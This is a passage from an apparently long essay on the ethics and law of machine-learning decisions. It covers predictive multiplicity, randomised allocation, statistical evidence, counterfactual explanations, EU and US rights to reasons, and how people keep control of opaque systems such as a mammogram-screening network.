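A and B agree about applicant 2 because they make the same mistake. With A as the baseline, ambiguity is 50 per cent, because at least one of B and C disagrees with A about each of applicants 1 to 5. Discrepancy is 40 per cent, because switching from A to C would change four predictions, while switching to B would change only two.

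When there are only two possible predictions, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore cannot exceed their combined errors, which gives a limit that Marx and colleagues prove:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the baseline) + ε

Here the limit is 2 × 20 per cent + 0, or 40 per cent, which the example reaches. If the baseline were wrong about only 2 per cent of people and ε were 1 per cent, switching to another model could change at most 5 per cent of the predictions. Ambiguity can exceed this limit, because different competitors may disagree with the baseline about different people.

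Marx and colleagues applied these measures to ProPublica's data on defendants scored by COMPAS. They allowed competitors to be 1 per cent less accurate than the best model. One competitor changed the predictions for over 17 per cent of people, and for 44 per cent, the prediction depended on which model was chosen. All of these models were weighted sums, which are fairly easy to read. Making a model readable does not make its predictions less arbitrary, because a defendant can follow every step of the calculation and still not know why the court used that model instead of another.

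The 44 per cent figure is a worst case, since it counts a person even if only one of a vast number of competing models disagrees about her. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "individual conflict ratio", which measures how much the models disagree about one person. A company could estimate it by training the same model several times with different settings. This will miss some competing models, but it works for any kind of model.

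The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Frohnapfel and colleagues interpret these requirements as obliging suppliers to report accuracy for individuals as well as for whole data sets. They argue that if equally good models give conflicting predictions about someone, none of them can predict reliably for that person, and the supplier should tell the organisation that uses the system.

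A bank using a language model can create competing models without any training by rewording the model's instructions. Two wordings may do equally well on past cases but lead to different decisions about particular applicants. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term "prompt multiplicity" and considers consistency alongside correctness. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same instructions can produce different decisions on the same file. To measure both effects, the bank could submit each application many times under several wordings of the instructions and count how often the decision changes.

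One remedy is to use the prediction that most of the models make. In the example, the majority of A, B and C would be wrong only about applicant 2, so the combined prediction would be 90 per cent accurate. This works because the three models mostly make different mistakes. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the models made the same mistakes, and combining them helped little.

### Does an arbitrary refusal wrong anyone?

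Suppose the bank's model A rejects applicant 1, who would have repaid, and she learns that an equally accurate model would have approved her. In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued that a decision like this may be arbitrary without wronging her.

Their argument concerns fields such as lending and hiring, where nothing dictates the criteria in advance. They ask what a rejected loan applicant could mean by complaining that the decision was arbitrary. A learned model applies its rule consistently, so she cannot complain that the bank had no rule. Her most plausible complaint is that the rule serves the bank's own aims badly, because it turned away a good customer. But the bank has no duty to applicants to make as much money as it can. It would wrong her if it broke a promise about its criteria or refused her because of her race, but those decisions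 would be wrong because of the broken promise or the discrimination, not because they were arbitrary.

Creel and Hellman see a serious moral problem when many institutions use the same rule. If ten banks all use model A, all ten will refuse applicant 1. Being shut out of borrowing or employment altogether damages a person's life so much that it needs a justification. An arbitrary rule cannot justify it, and even a rule that serves the banks' aims may not. The same could easily happen in hiring. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, report that over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 use the same supplier of hiring software, though some may adapt it to their own needs.

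Creel and Hellman suggest that institutions keep several equally good models and draw one at random for each decision. If ten banks did this with A, B and C, each would have a one in three chance of refusing applicant 1. The chance that all ten would refuse her is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Each bank would still make two mistakes per ten applicants on average, but the mistakes would no longer all affect the same people.

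The claim that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody holds only for institutions that owe the person nothing more than honest and lawful treatment. A hospital owes its patients careful diagnosis, so a patient whose treatment depended on a random seed has a much stronger complaint than a loan applicant. If Frohnapfel and colleagues are right about the AI Act, the law may also create a duty where morality alone would not.

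There is also a difficulty within lending, because Creel and Hellman accept that people should consider the interests of those their actions affect. A bank can find the applicants whose results depend on the seed by training its model a few more times with different seeds. If this costs little and the loan matters a great deal to an applicant, a bank that doesn't do it has arguably ignored her interests, even though it has no duty to maximise its profits.

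Drawing models at random helps only people the models disagree about. It would have done little for a child like Bella, whom nearly every method would have misjudged. Creel and Hellman expect models trained on similar data to make similar mistakes, so having more suppliers might not be enough either.

It can also cause harm. Suppose applicant 4 would default, so A and B are right to refuse her and only C would approve the loan. If she applies to ten banks that each draw a model at random, the probability that at least one will lend to her is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98 per cent. This mistake is more serious than an unnecessary job interview, which wastes an afternoon, because a loan she cannot repay may hurt her as much as the bank.

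### Giving people a chance

Jain and colleagues go further and argue that fairness often requires some randomness when there is not enough of a good for everyone who deserves it. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who distinguishes a person's claim to a good from the benefit of giving it to her. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51 per cent chance of surviving with it and the other 49 per cent. Giving it to the first patient does slightly more good. But the second patient has almost as strong a claim, and a rule that always picks the higher number gives that claim no weight. Broome would hold a lottery in which stronger claims have better odds, so that everyone with a claim has some chance.

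The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can be very unfair when the claims differ greatly in strength. If one patient would almost certainly survive and the other would almost certainly die, it would be terrible for the second to win. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend a partial lottery. If 400 people want 100 places on a training course, the 50 with the strongest claims get places, and the next 100 enter a weighted draw for the other 50.

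They tested this idea on Swiss records from 2003, using models to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year without help. In the data, 44 per cent of people did. When places went to the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63.3 per cent of those selected turned out to be long-term unemployed. Filling half of the places by a draw near the cut-off lowered this figure by only 0.8 percentage points. In another version, they trained 11 models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's chance depended on how many models had ranked them there. With random forests, this version filled about a third of the places by draw and lowered the figure by 0.2 points.

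Some people will object to any loss, because each place given to someone who would have found work anyway is one that someone else needed. Jain and colleagues reply that the loss may be smaller than it appears, because the models are too uncertain to rank people near the cut-off reliably. This reply is convincing for the Swiss data, where even the top choices were wrong more than a third of the time. It would be less convincing if the predictions were very accurate, because using a lottery would then mean knowingly passing over people with stronger claims.

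A more serious problem is that the odds still come from the models. If every model badly underestimates someone's claim, she may not enter the draw. Jain and colleagues found people in the Swiss data whom all the models had misjudged, and suggested a separate draw for people whose records are unlike most of the training data. This separate draw reduced accuracy slightly more than a draw near the cut-off did, and it offered only about 1 to 3 per cent of the places to a fifth of the people.

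The argument from claims also doesn't fit every decision. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court has to judge each defendant on the facts, not by comparison with other defendants. The argument may not fit ordinary lending either. A bank that accepts everyone below a certain risk has no fixed number of loans to share out, so approving one applicant need not mean refusing another.

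A lottery and a hidden random seed both leave part of the decision to chance, but the lottery has a clear advantage because somebody has to set it up, choose the odds and defend them in public. Telling a rejected applicant that she lost a draw is also more honest than telling her that the model rated her less deserving.

### What a deployer can answer for

An organisation can be held responsible for relying on a model that it knew would make a certain number of mistakes, though not for failing to foresee a particular divorce or death. Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers first check whether the predictions are accurate enough for the purpose and whether a complicated model beats a simple one or an expert. A bank that skipped these checks could not excuse its errors by saying that each one was unforeseeable.

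The bank also needs separate figures for each kind of mistake, because it loses money on bad loans while wrongful refusals harm applicants. It could estimate the number of wrongful refusals by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording how many repay. This would cost some money, and the bank would have to limit the sample to loans whose failure would not ruin the borrower.

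Predictive multiplicity makes the bank more responsible for its choice of model. If only one model had the best accuracy, the bank could justify its choice by accuracy alone. When many models are equally accurate, it needs another reason, and it can look for a model that treats groups more equally or that applicants can understand. Frohnapfel and colleagues cite legal scholarship suggesting that firms should search for less discriminatory models. The bank should record which models it compared and why it chose one. Otherwise, a critic could reasonably suspect that it kept retraining until it got the refusals it wanted.

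When models disagree about a person, Lockfisch and colleagues recommend leaving the decision to a human expert. This makes sense in a hospital, where a doctor can order another test. It is less useful if a loan officer sees only the file the models used, because she may be guessing too. Jain and colleagues note that judges often disagree about the same case, and that mistakes from human inconsistency fall more heavily on some groups because of prejudice.

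Finally, the bank can prepare to correct mistakes before it knows which applicants they will affect. If it expects 50,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 4 per cent of applicants, it should plan for about 2,000 wrongful refusals and employ enough people to hear appeals. An applicant should not have to prove that anyone was careless, since a bank can be careful and still be wrong about her. Running the same file through the same model again will usually produce the same answer, so the reviewer must be able to consider facts the model was not given, such as the basement that Charles's mother could have mentioned to explain his grades.

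## What is owed to the person in a particular case

Most of the 15 points that the applicant scored on Chi and Birbil's scorecard came from one late payment. Suppose she missed the payment because she spent five weeks in hospital after a car crash, and made it the day she got home. The lender's data include the late payment but not the crash. If the lender refuses her because borrowers with similar records often default, has it wronged her?

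### Finer classes and single people

Weinberger hopes that machine learning will raise the standing of particular cases. He thinks people in the West have long treated general laws as a higher truth than the details they cover. He points out that the generalisations a machine learns come from details and may hold only in narrow situations, much as the solution to a murder mystery fits only that murder. He suggests that paying attention to details could teach people to value differences that general categories hide, but he calls this idea "worryingly vague" and admits that valuing such differences is still far from achieving a more just world.

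In lending, the idea has some merit. The scorecard adds 9 points for any late payment, whoever made it. A neural network that uses 223 facts could give the same late payment less weight if the borrower had paid on time for 15 years before it and ever since, so that applicant might well do better with the network.

But the network still predicts her future from what happened to past borrowers whose facts resembled hers. If another woman has the same 223 values but paid late because she forgot, the network must give both women the same risk. A more "particular" judgment can therefore mean one that considers the woman herself or one that uses a narrower class of borrowers. Machine learning offers the second kind. Weinberger's comparison with a murder mystery fails here because a detective can use a clue that nobody thought of in advance, while the network cannot use a fact for which it has no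 input.

### The gatecrasher

Philosophers of law have long argued about whether it is fair to judge someone by what other people did. Much of the debate concerns an example that L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid and the other 501 climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission and have no other evidence against him. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1 per cent, and a civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. Yet most people think he should win. If he lost, the organisers could sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 payments, 499 of them from people who had already paid.

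The low percentage is only part of the trouble. If just ten people had paid, the probability would be 99 per cent, and many people would still hesitate. Compare this with a steward who correctly identifies fence-climbers and ticket-holders 80 per cent of the time, and who says she saw the man climb over. In Cohen's original case, her word raises the probability from 50.1 to about 80 per cent:

(0.501 × 0.8) ÷ (0.501 × 0.8 + 0.499 × 0.2) ≈ 0.80

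Many people would accept this as proof in a civil case, although it leaves far more room for error than the 99 per cent did.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the steward's evidence is causally connected to the man's own act in the right way. If he climbed the fence, that caused the steward to say so, but it does not explain why the ticket count points to him in particular. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that the test is whether the evidence would have been different if he had paid. The steward would probably not have accused him, while the ticket count would have been almost the same. They also argued that if courts relied on such counts, a spectator would have little reason to buy a ticket, because buying one would barely change his chance of losing in court.

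Other philosophers doubt that there is a deep difference between statistical evidence and testimony. Frederick Schauer pointed out that trusting a witness also relies on a generalisation, that witnesses of that kind have usually been right. A court that refuses strong statistics in favour of weaker testimony will make more mistakes. This is a good objection to the view that courts should avoid generalisations altogether. It is weaker against Enoch and his colleagues, who can accept that both kinds of evidence are statistical and still care how each would have changed if the facts had been different.

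The loan applicant's position is only partly like the spectator's. Her late payment was her own act, but predicting a future default from it relies on how other borrowers behaved. No forecast could easily pass the test Enoch and his colleagues propose, because her file would look the same today whether or not she went on to repay. If lenders had to meet that test, they could hardly lend at all, whether they used a computer or not.

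The test suits courts better than lenders, because a court that rules against the spectator finds that he did something wrong, while a lender that refuses a loan only declines a risk. The applicant has a stronger complaint if the lender treats her score as a finding about her character, or if the refusal does her as much harm as a penalty would.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits a person merely because it is accurate on average. Before harming her, the decision-maker must take care to rule out that she is an exception, and must take more care when the harm would be greater.

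Cen and Raghavan compare this with American law on the death penalty. In 1976 the Supreme Court held in *Woodson v. North Carolina* that a state could not make death the automatic sentence for a crime, and that the sentencing court had to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. Cen and Raghavan would apply a weaker version of this requirement to less serious decisions, with only a cursory check where little is at stake.

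Under the right to be an exception, a lender would have to consider the harm that a refusal might do, how much relevant information the model uses about the applicant, and how uncertain the prediction remains. A lender who does this carefully can still misjudge an applicant without violating her right, because the right does not guarantee a correct decision. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate everyone's right, even though some of the sentences would happen to be correct.

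The proposal would also change who has to prove what. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge by Eric Loomis, whose judge had consulted the secret COMPAS tool before sentencing him to six years in prison. The court reasoned in part that Loomis could have denied or explained the information about him used in the assessment. Cen and Raghavan object that this put an enormous burden on him, and that the tool's accuracy on average did not show that it suited his case. Under their procedure, a person would first show that the decision-maker had neglected harm, information or uncertainty. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would take too many resources or hurt other people disproportionately, and the person could then propose a workable alternative.

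Cen and Raghavan advise decision-makers to choose the less harmful option when they are too uncertain, but leave the measurement of harm to other writers. In lending, the less harmful option may be unclear, because a loan the applicant cannot repay could hurt her more than a refusal. A second difficulty is that an estimate of uncertainty describes a class of applicants. If the lender finds that its model is wrong about 30 per cent of applicants with files like hers, it still knows nothing about the crash, but it has a good reason to ask her whether the file leaves anything out.

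### The applicant's file and her story

In *The Moral Affordances of Construing People as Cases* (discussed on the Sage Sociology podcast, 2023), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat explains why people so often respond to algorithms with stories. Algorithms require people to be described as cases, like rows in a table with the same columns for everyone. This leaves out most of a person's motives and circumstances, and how one event led to another. A story keeps these, so it can show why something happened and whether the person was to blame.

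Kiviat connects this with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative and noncomparative justice. Comparative justice concerns how people fare in relation to one another, such as whether men and women with similar records get loans equally often. Noncomparative justice concerns whether a person gets what she is due, however others fare. If judges sent every jaywalker to prison for ten years, each sentence would be unjust even though all jaywalkers were treated equally.

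Tables make comparative injustice easier to find, and ProPublica needed one to count COMPAS's errors by race. But to judge what someone deserves, people usually need to know what led up to her action. Kiviat observes that computer scientists have proposed many definitions of algorithmic fairness, including 20 prominent ones in a single survey, and that almost all of them are comparative.

The American debate about medical debt shows what such definitions leave out. Some regulators and consumer advocates want credit scores to ignore unpaid medical bills, whether or not the bills help predict default. They point to how people come to owe the money. For example, an ambulance may take an unconscious patient to an expensive hospital, and her insurer may then be slow to pay. They argue that nobody should hold such a debt against her, even if she is the only person this ever happens to.

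The loan applicant's crash could matter because it shows that her late payment is a poor sign of what she will do next, or because it shows that she does not deserve to be refused. In the first case, the lender should want to know about the crash for the sake of its own profits. But people who pay late from a hospital bed might default as often as other late payers, perhaps because they lost their jobs because of their injuries. The crash would then not change the forecast, and she could complain only that the refusal is undeserved. That complaint has less force against a lender than against a court, since a loan is not a reward for good conduct. A lender that excused every missed payment that was not the borrower's fault would lend to some people who could not repay.

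Kiviat does not think stories are better overall. A person absorbed in the details of one life can lose sight of how others fare, so stories can let bias back in. A review in the legal scholarship journal Jotwell describes a study by Kiviat, Greene and Yoon in which landlords who considered each applicant as a whole were more likely than those who used screening algorithms to forgive even some serious-looking criminal histories. This may be kinder, but a landlord could find it easier to forgive people who remind him of himself. A lender that listens to stories should therefore record whose stories its staff accept.

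### Whether more data would help

The lender could collect more data, including hospital stays. This would fill one gap in the applicant's file, but every added fact divides past borrowers into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, so 150,000 past borrowers would average about 146 per combination. Twenty facts have more than a million combinations, most of which would have no borrowers. Cen and Raghavan make this point about methods that predict from a person's nearest neighbours. Other methods handle the shortage by assuming that people with roughly similar records behave alike, which is the treatment the applicant objected to.

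Suppose the lender finds 200 past borrowers who paid late while in hospital, and 30 of them later defaulted. Her estimated risk falls from 26.8 to 15 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. This is a better estimate, but she could still say that the lender had judged her by what 200 strangers did, and a lender with a limit of 10 per cent would still refuse her.

Data collected today also cannot capture later events, such as the death of Bella's father. Cen and Raghavan imagine someone deciding whether to lock up a newborn for life based on a prediction of whether the child will commit murder. Even a prediction that used everything anyone could know at birth would not justify it. They also argue that when a college predicts how a student will do, it holds her responsible for the performance of earlier students, although she is free to do better than they did. "Responsible"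 is too strong if the college only wants a forecast, but the argument is right when people present a forecast as what the student deserves.

In 2022, Cen and Raghavan also wrote that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs, while a judge can consider new kinds of information. Large language models have since weakened this contrast. A lender could give one the applicant's file and her letter about the crash, even if nobody had planned for crashes. This comes closer to hearing her story than adding a column would. However, any sentence in the letter might affect the decision for a bad reason, as the sentence about religion did in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. Somebody would also have to check that the letter was true.

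More data therefore helps with the complaint that the lender missed something relevant, but not if someone objects to any judgment based on other people's behaviour or thinks the lender should not count a blameless late payment at all. It also reduces her privacy, and she may not want a lender to have her medical records.

### The smallest change that would have got her the loan

The applicant can explain the late payment only if she finds out that it mattered. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people how their data would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest such change. Write x for the applicant's facts, x′ for an altered version of them, f for the model and y′ for the output she wants. A computer searches for the x′ that minimises

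λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the altered file is from getting the desired output, and d measures how far it is from her real file. The number λ sets the relative importance of the two, and the computer raises it until the output is close enough to y′. A common choice for the distance is

d(x, x′) = sum over all facts of (size of the change ÷ typical spread of that fact)

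The typical spread is the median distance of past borrowers from the median borrower. Dividing by it makes years of age and dollars of debt comparable. With a neural network, the computer can follow slopes as it does in training, but it adjusts the applicant's facts instead of the weights.

The scorecard can be worked through by hand. The applicant's 15 points come from using 60 per cent of her credit limit (6), nine credit lines (1), a mortgage (−1) and the late payment (9). She needs 9 or fewer, for an estimated risk of 2.8 per cent.

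| Change to her file | New total |
|---|---|
| No late payment | 6 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 6 |
| Uses none of her credit limit | 0 + 1 − 1 + 9 = 9 |
| Uses 10 per cent of her limit and has seven credit lines | 1 + 0 − 1 + 9 = 9 |

All three changes would get her the loan. Suppose the typical spread is 0.25 for the share of credit in use and 4 for the number of credit lines. The distance from her real file is then 0.6 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4 for clearing her balances and 0.5 ÷ 0.25 + 2 ÷ 4 = 2.5 for the combined change in the last row, so clearing the balances is slightly closer. If borrowers differed less in the share of credit they used, with a spread of 0.1, the distances would be 6 and 5.5, and the combined change would be closer.

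The recommendation also depends on λ. If λ is 1, the penalty for leaving her file alone is only (0.268 − 0.028)², or about 0.06, so the computer would recommend no change. If λ is 1,000, the penalty for leaving the file alone is 57.6, and the penalty for clearing the balances is 2.4. The formula also needs adjusting for the late payment. If most borrowers have never paid late, the typical spread for late payments is zero, and the designers have to choose another scale.

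The two changes to her borrowing lead to different advice. If her limit is $20,000 and she owes $12,000, she has to repay all $12,000 to use none of her limit, but she can keep all nine accounts. The other advice requires her to close two accounts and use 10% of her remaining limit. If closing them lowers her limit by $4,000, to $16,000, she can owe $1,600 and needs to repay only $10,400. Both statements are true of the model, but a lender that gave her only the first would have hidden the cheaper option.

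She cannot act on the change in the first row, because the late payment is in the past. But it is the most useful change for contesting the refusal, because she can see from it that she should mention the hospital. Wachter and colleagues discuss explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result in future. The smallest change is not always the best one for any of these purposes, so a lender should offer several counterfactuals, including some about facts the applicant cannot change.

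*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) gives a reason to care about such advice even if the model is accurate and fair. People plan their lives around decisions about jobs, education and insurance. Someone who does not know what affects these decisions cannot prepare for them, so opacity reduces her control over her own life. This argument avoids the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticized, because it applies equally to a secretive human committee. It also suggests that lenders should tell people, before they apply, what affects the decision.

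Counterfactuals are less reliable guides when the model is opaque. The smallest change that reverses a network's decision may shift dozens of facts by tiny amounts, like the invisible changes that made a network label a panda as a gibbon, and mean nothing to the applicant. Designers can restrict the search to changes in a few facts that people understand. Because of predictive multiplicity, an equally accurate network might also have given her different advice. And if the lender retrains its model while she is paying off her debts, she may follow all the advice and still be refused, unless the lender promises to honour it.

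A counterfactual is also given only to the applicant, so other people cannot learn from it how lenders treat illness in general. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who use computers to govern people owe explanations to the whole political community, whose members must be able to tell whether the power over them is legitimate. It is doubtful that a single bank "governs" its applicants, but the argument is stronger for a company whose scores many banks, landlords and insurers use.

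### What the law requires

European and American law give the applicant some rights to reasons, none of which depends on the model being readable. For fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither explained the assessment properly nor given adequate reasons why it could not.

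The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a list of every step in the computation is not enough, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company might instead give her a counterfactual explanation, telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

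To comply, a lender with an opaque network has to test which facts affected the result. Handing over 79,051 weights would not be enough, and neither would a plausible account that did not match the network's behaviour, even if it met Esposito's test of successful communication. When a lender automates a decision about whether to enter into a contract, the GDPR also lets the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She could use these rights to tell someone about the crash.

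The EU's AI Act adds a right that can apply even when a human officer makes the final decision. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, and that have legal or similarly significant effects which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A lender that refused a loan would have to explain its reasons and how the officer used the network's score.

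It is uncertain whether people can use Article 86 yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, along with the main duties of the companies that make and use them, until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that it has no "high-risk" system until then, while an applicant could reply that lawmakers left Article 86 out of the postponement. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For this reason, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that it will have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

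American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help her. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she might learn that the reasons were a late payment and high balances, but not how much she would have to repay to be approved.

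A lender can easily read these reasons off a scorecard. With a network, it must estimate which facts mattered most, and different methods may produce different lists. The duty is the same in both cases, so a lender that cannot identify the true reasons for a network's refusals cannot lawfully rely on the network to refuse credit.

Under Regulation B, a lender that considers credit history must also consider, at the applicant's request, information suggesting that the history does not accurately reflect her creditworthiness. She could send the lender a letter from the hospital. A model with no input for such a letter cannot take it into account, so the lender needs a person or some other process to consider it. The rule does not specify how much weight the letter should have.

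## What it means to control a system that no one fully understands

The letter about the crash helps the loan applicant only if someone at the lender has the power to act on it. Many people would say that this person keeps the system under human control. Writers on opacity use "control" in several senses, and only some of them require a model that people can understand.

Suppose a hospital's breast-screening programme uses a neural network to read mammograms. The hospital calls back the women whose images the network flags and screens everyone else again two years later. Nobody at the hospital or at the company that supplied the network can explain how it reaches its outputs.

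### Explanations as levers

Weinberger thinks that explanations have given people in the West a better chance of manipulating things, and also a sense of entitlement. Because people could explain the world, they could regard ruling it as "the responsible act of rational creatures" and not as a grab for power. In this outlook, which he calls the "metaphysics of control", the world is a resource for people to use up, and for a long time "people" meant only certain privileged classes. He blames it for centuries of harm to the people ruled under it and to the planet.

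Weinberger wants people to keep control, and he accepts that machine learning gives them much more of it. But a learned model can be impossible to explain and its outputs are always statistical, so he hopes for mastery without arrogance or "the often blinding confidence of knowledge". Working with the hospital's neural network would remind a radiologist daily that she does not understand it.

She might just as easily stop thinking about it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, among the human weaknesses that should limit the use of such systems. A network that is nearly always right gives its users few reminders that it can fail. Weinberger offers no evidence that opacity makes people humble, and he calls the opinion that closes his essay "unsupported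 and irresponsible".

### Predicting and intervening

Weinberger's earlier Aeon essay, *Our world is a black box*, gives a more concrete example of control without explanation. He imagines DeepMetab, a model that is good at predicting how the human body reacts to combinations of causes. Doctors, researchers and hypochondriacs use it to ask "What if?" questions about the body, and it becomes the most important source of knowledge about the body even though nobody understands how the model works.

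Whether DeepMetab could answer such questions depends on its data. Suppose it learned from the health records of 200 people. Of the 100 who exercise, 80 take a vitamin supplement, and of the 100 who do not exercise, 20 take it. The supplement has no effect, but 10 per cent of the people who exercise fall ill, compared with 30 per cent of those who do not. Among the 100 people who take the supplement, 14 fall ill (8 who exercise and 6 who do not). Among the 100 who do not take it, 26 fall ill (2 who exercise and 24 who do not). Taking the supplement therefore predicts good health, and would continue to do so for new patients from the same population. But if a doctor gave it to everyone, 20 per cent would still fall ill.

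The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(ill | takes it) is the risk among people who happen to take the supplement, here 0.14. P(ill | do(takes it)) is the risk if someone makes everybody take it. If exercise is the only thing that affects both supplement use and illness,

P(ill | do(takes it)) = P(ill | takes it, exercises) × P(exercises) + P(ill | takes it, does not exercise) × P(does not exercise)

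which is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. The records cannot show that exercise is the only such factor. Somebody has to know that already, or run an experiment.

This is a serious objection to using good predictions to choose interventions, but it applies to readable models as well as opaque ones. Caruana's readable pneumonia model had also learned the asthma pattern, and a hospital that acted on it would have killed people. A network that nobody can read could predict the effects of treatments quite well if it learned from randomized trials of those treatments. Weinberger may have such data in mind, since he writes of the body's reaction to *causes*. Such data would be hard to collect for combinations of many treatments.

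Doctors can use lithium to control an illness without being able to explain how the drug works. But they lack a good way to predict when it will fail, for example in a patient with an unusual disease, and understanding the mechanism would mainly help with that.

The screening hospital is in a similar position with its network. Staff know that if they lower the score at which the network flags an image, it will flag more women. If it misses tumours in dense breast tissue, nobody knows which of its weights to change, but engineers can retrain it with more images of that kind and see whether it improves. Weinberger mentions a similar method, in which engineers adjust a model's training settings until its results are fairer, without necessarily knowing how the adjustment works.

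### The thermostat and the sealed box

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, made trial and error the centre of a theory of control. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he imagined an engineer who is given a sealed box, changes its inputs, records its outputs and works out what he can. Ashby thought people treat much of the world this way. A child, for example, learns to open a door by moving the handle, without seeing the latch. But boxes with different contents can produce the same record, so the engineer learns only how his box behaves under the inputs he tried, not what is inside it.

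*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws on Ashby to describe a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the desired temperature, adjusts the heating, and measures again. The homeowner can control the temperature this way without knowing how the boiler works.

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit on any such loop. Suppose a room would be as cold as the air outside if it had no heating, and each setting of the heater adds a fixed number of degrees. The outdoor temperature takes one of six values, and the heater can add 10, 20 or 30 degrees. The owner wants the room to stay within 2 degrees of 20°C. This is one of the best rules that the thermostat could follow:

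| Outdoors (°C) | Heater adds | Room (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 30 | 20 |
| −5 | 30 | 25 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 10 | 25 |

In half of these conditions the room is too warm, and no cleverer rule could hold it at a single temperature. At any one setting, different weather produces a different room temperature, so

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

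or 6 ÷ 3 = 2. A heater with six settings, from 5 to 30 degrees in steps of five, could keep the room at 20°C in all six conditions.

A controller with enough settings can still fail. A thermostat that measured the room once a year would be useless with any heater. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do in operation (its effective variety). If a powerful heater is configured never to run at full power, its extra capacity doesn't help in a blizzard.

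The people who supervise the screening network need their own feedback loop. They can count the cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, but this takes time. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine in January and the network misses tumours on its images, some of the women affected will learn of their cancer only at their next screening. Staff can spot some problems sooner by tracking the share of women the network flags. If the hospital screens 500 women a week and the network usually flags 15, a fall to 5 would happen by chance less than once in 300 weeks, so staff should investigate at once. But if a fault made the network miss ten cancers and raise ten extra false alarms, the share would stay the same and staff would not notice.

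They also need a way to respond to a fault, and the obvious one is to switch the network off and have radiologists read every image. A hospital that has dismissed half its radiologists because the network saved so much work may see the fault but be unable to do anything about it. A hospital whose radiologists could overrule the network but never do has high intrinsic variety but very little effective variety.

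Feedback requires some kind of model, though not a transparent one. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator must be a model of whatever it regulates, which Chin and colleagues take to mean that the decision-maker must be able to estimate what its interventions will do. The hospital has to know what will happen if it lowers the network's threshold, and it can learn this from past results. Opacity is a bigger problem for the other half of Ashby's calculation. The owner of the house knows what sort of weather to expect, but nobody can list the kinds of image that would make an opaque network fail, so the hospital cannot work out whether it has enough responses.

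### Tracking and tracing

People ask whether weapons that select their own targets respond to moral reasons, a question nobody asks about a thermostat controlling temperature. They ask because someone should answer for a wrongful killing, and it seems unfair to blame a person who had no control. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of "meaningful human control" for such weapons.

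One common proposal is to keep a "human in the loop" who must give approval before the system continues. Wood and Rebera explain why this may achieve little. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow all of its steps, may defer to it out of habit, or may be too slow, as anyone would be in high-frequency trading. For example, a radiologist who has ten seconds to approve each of the network's readings has almost no control over them.

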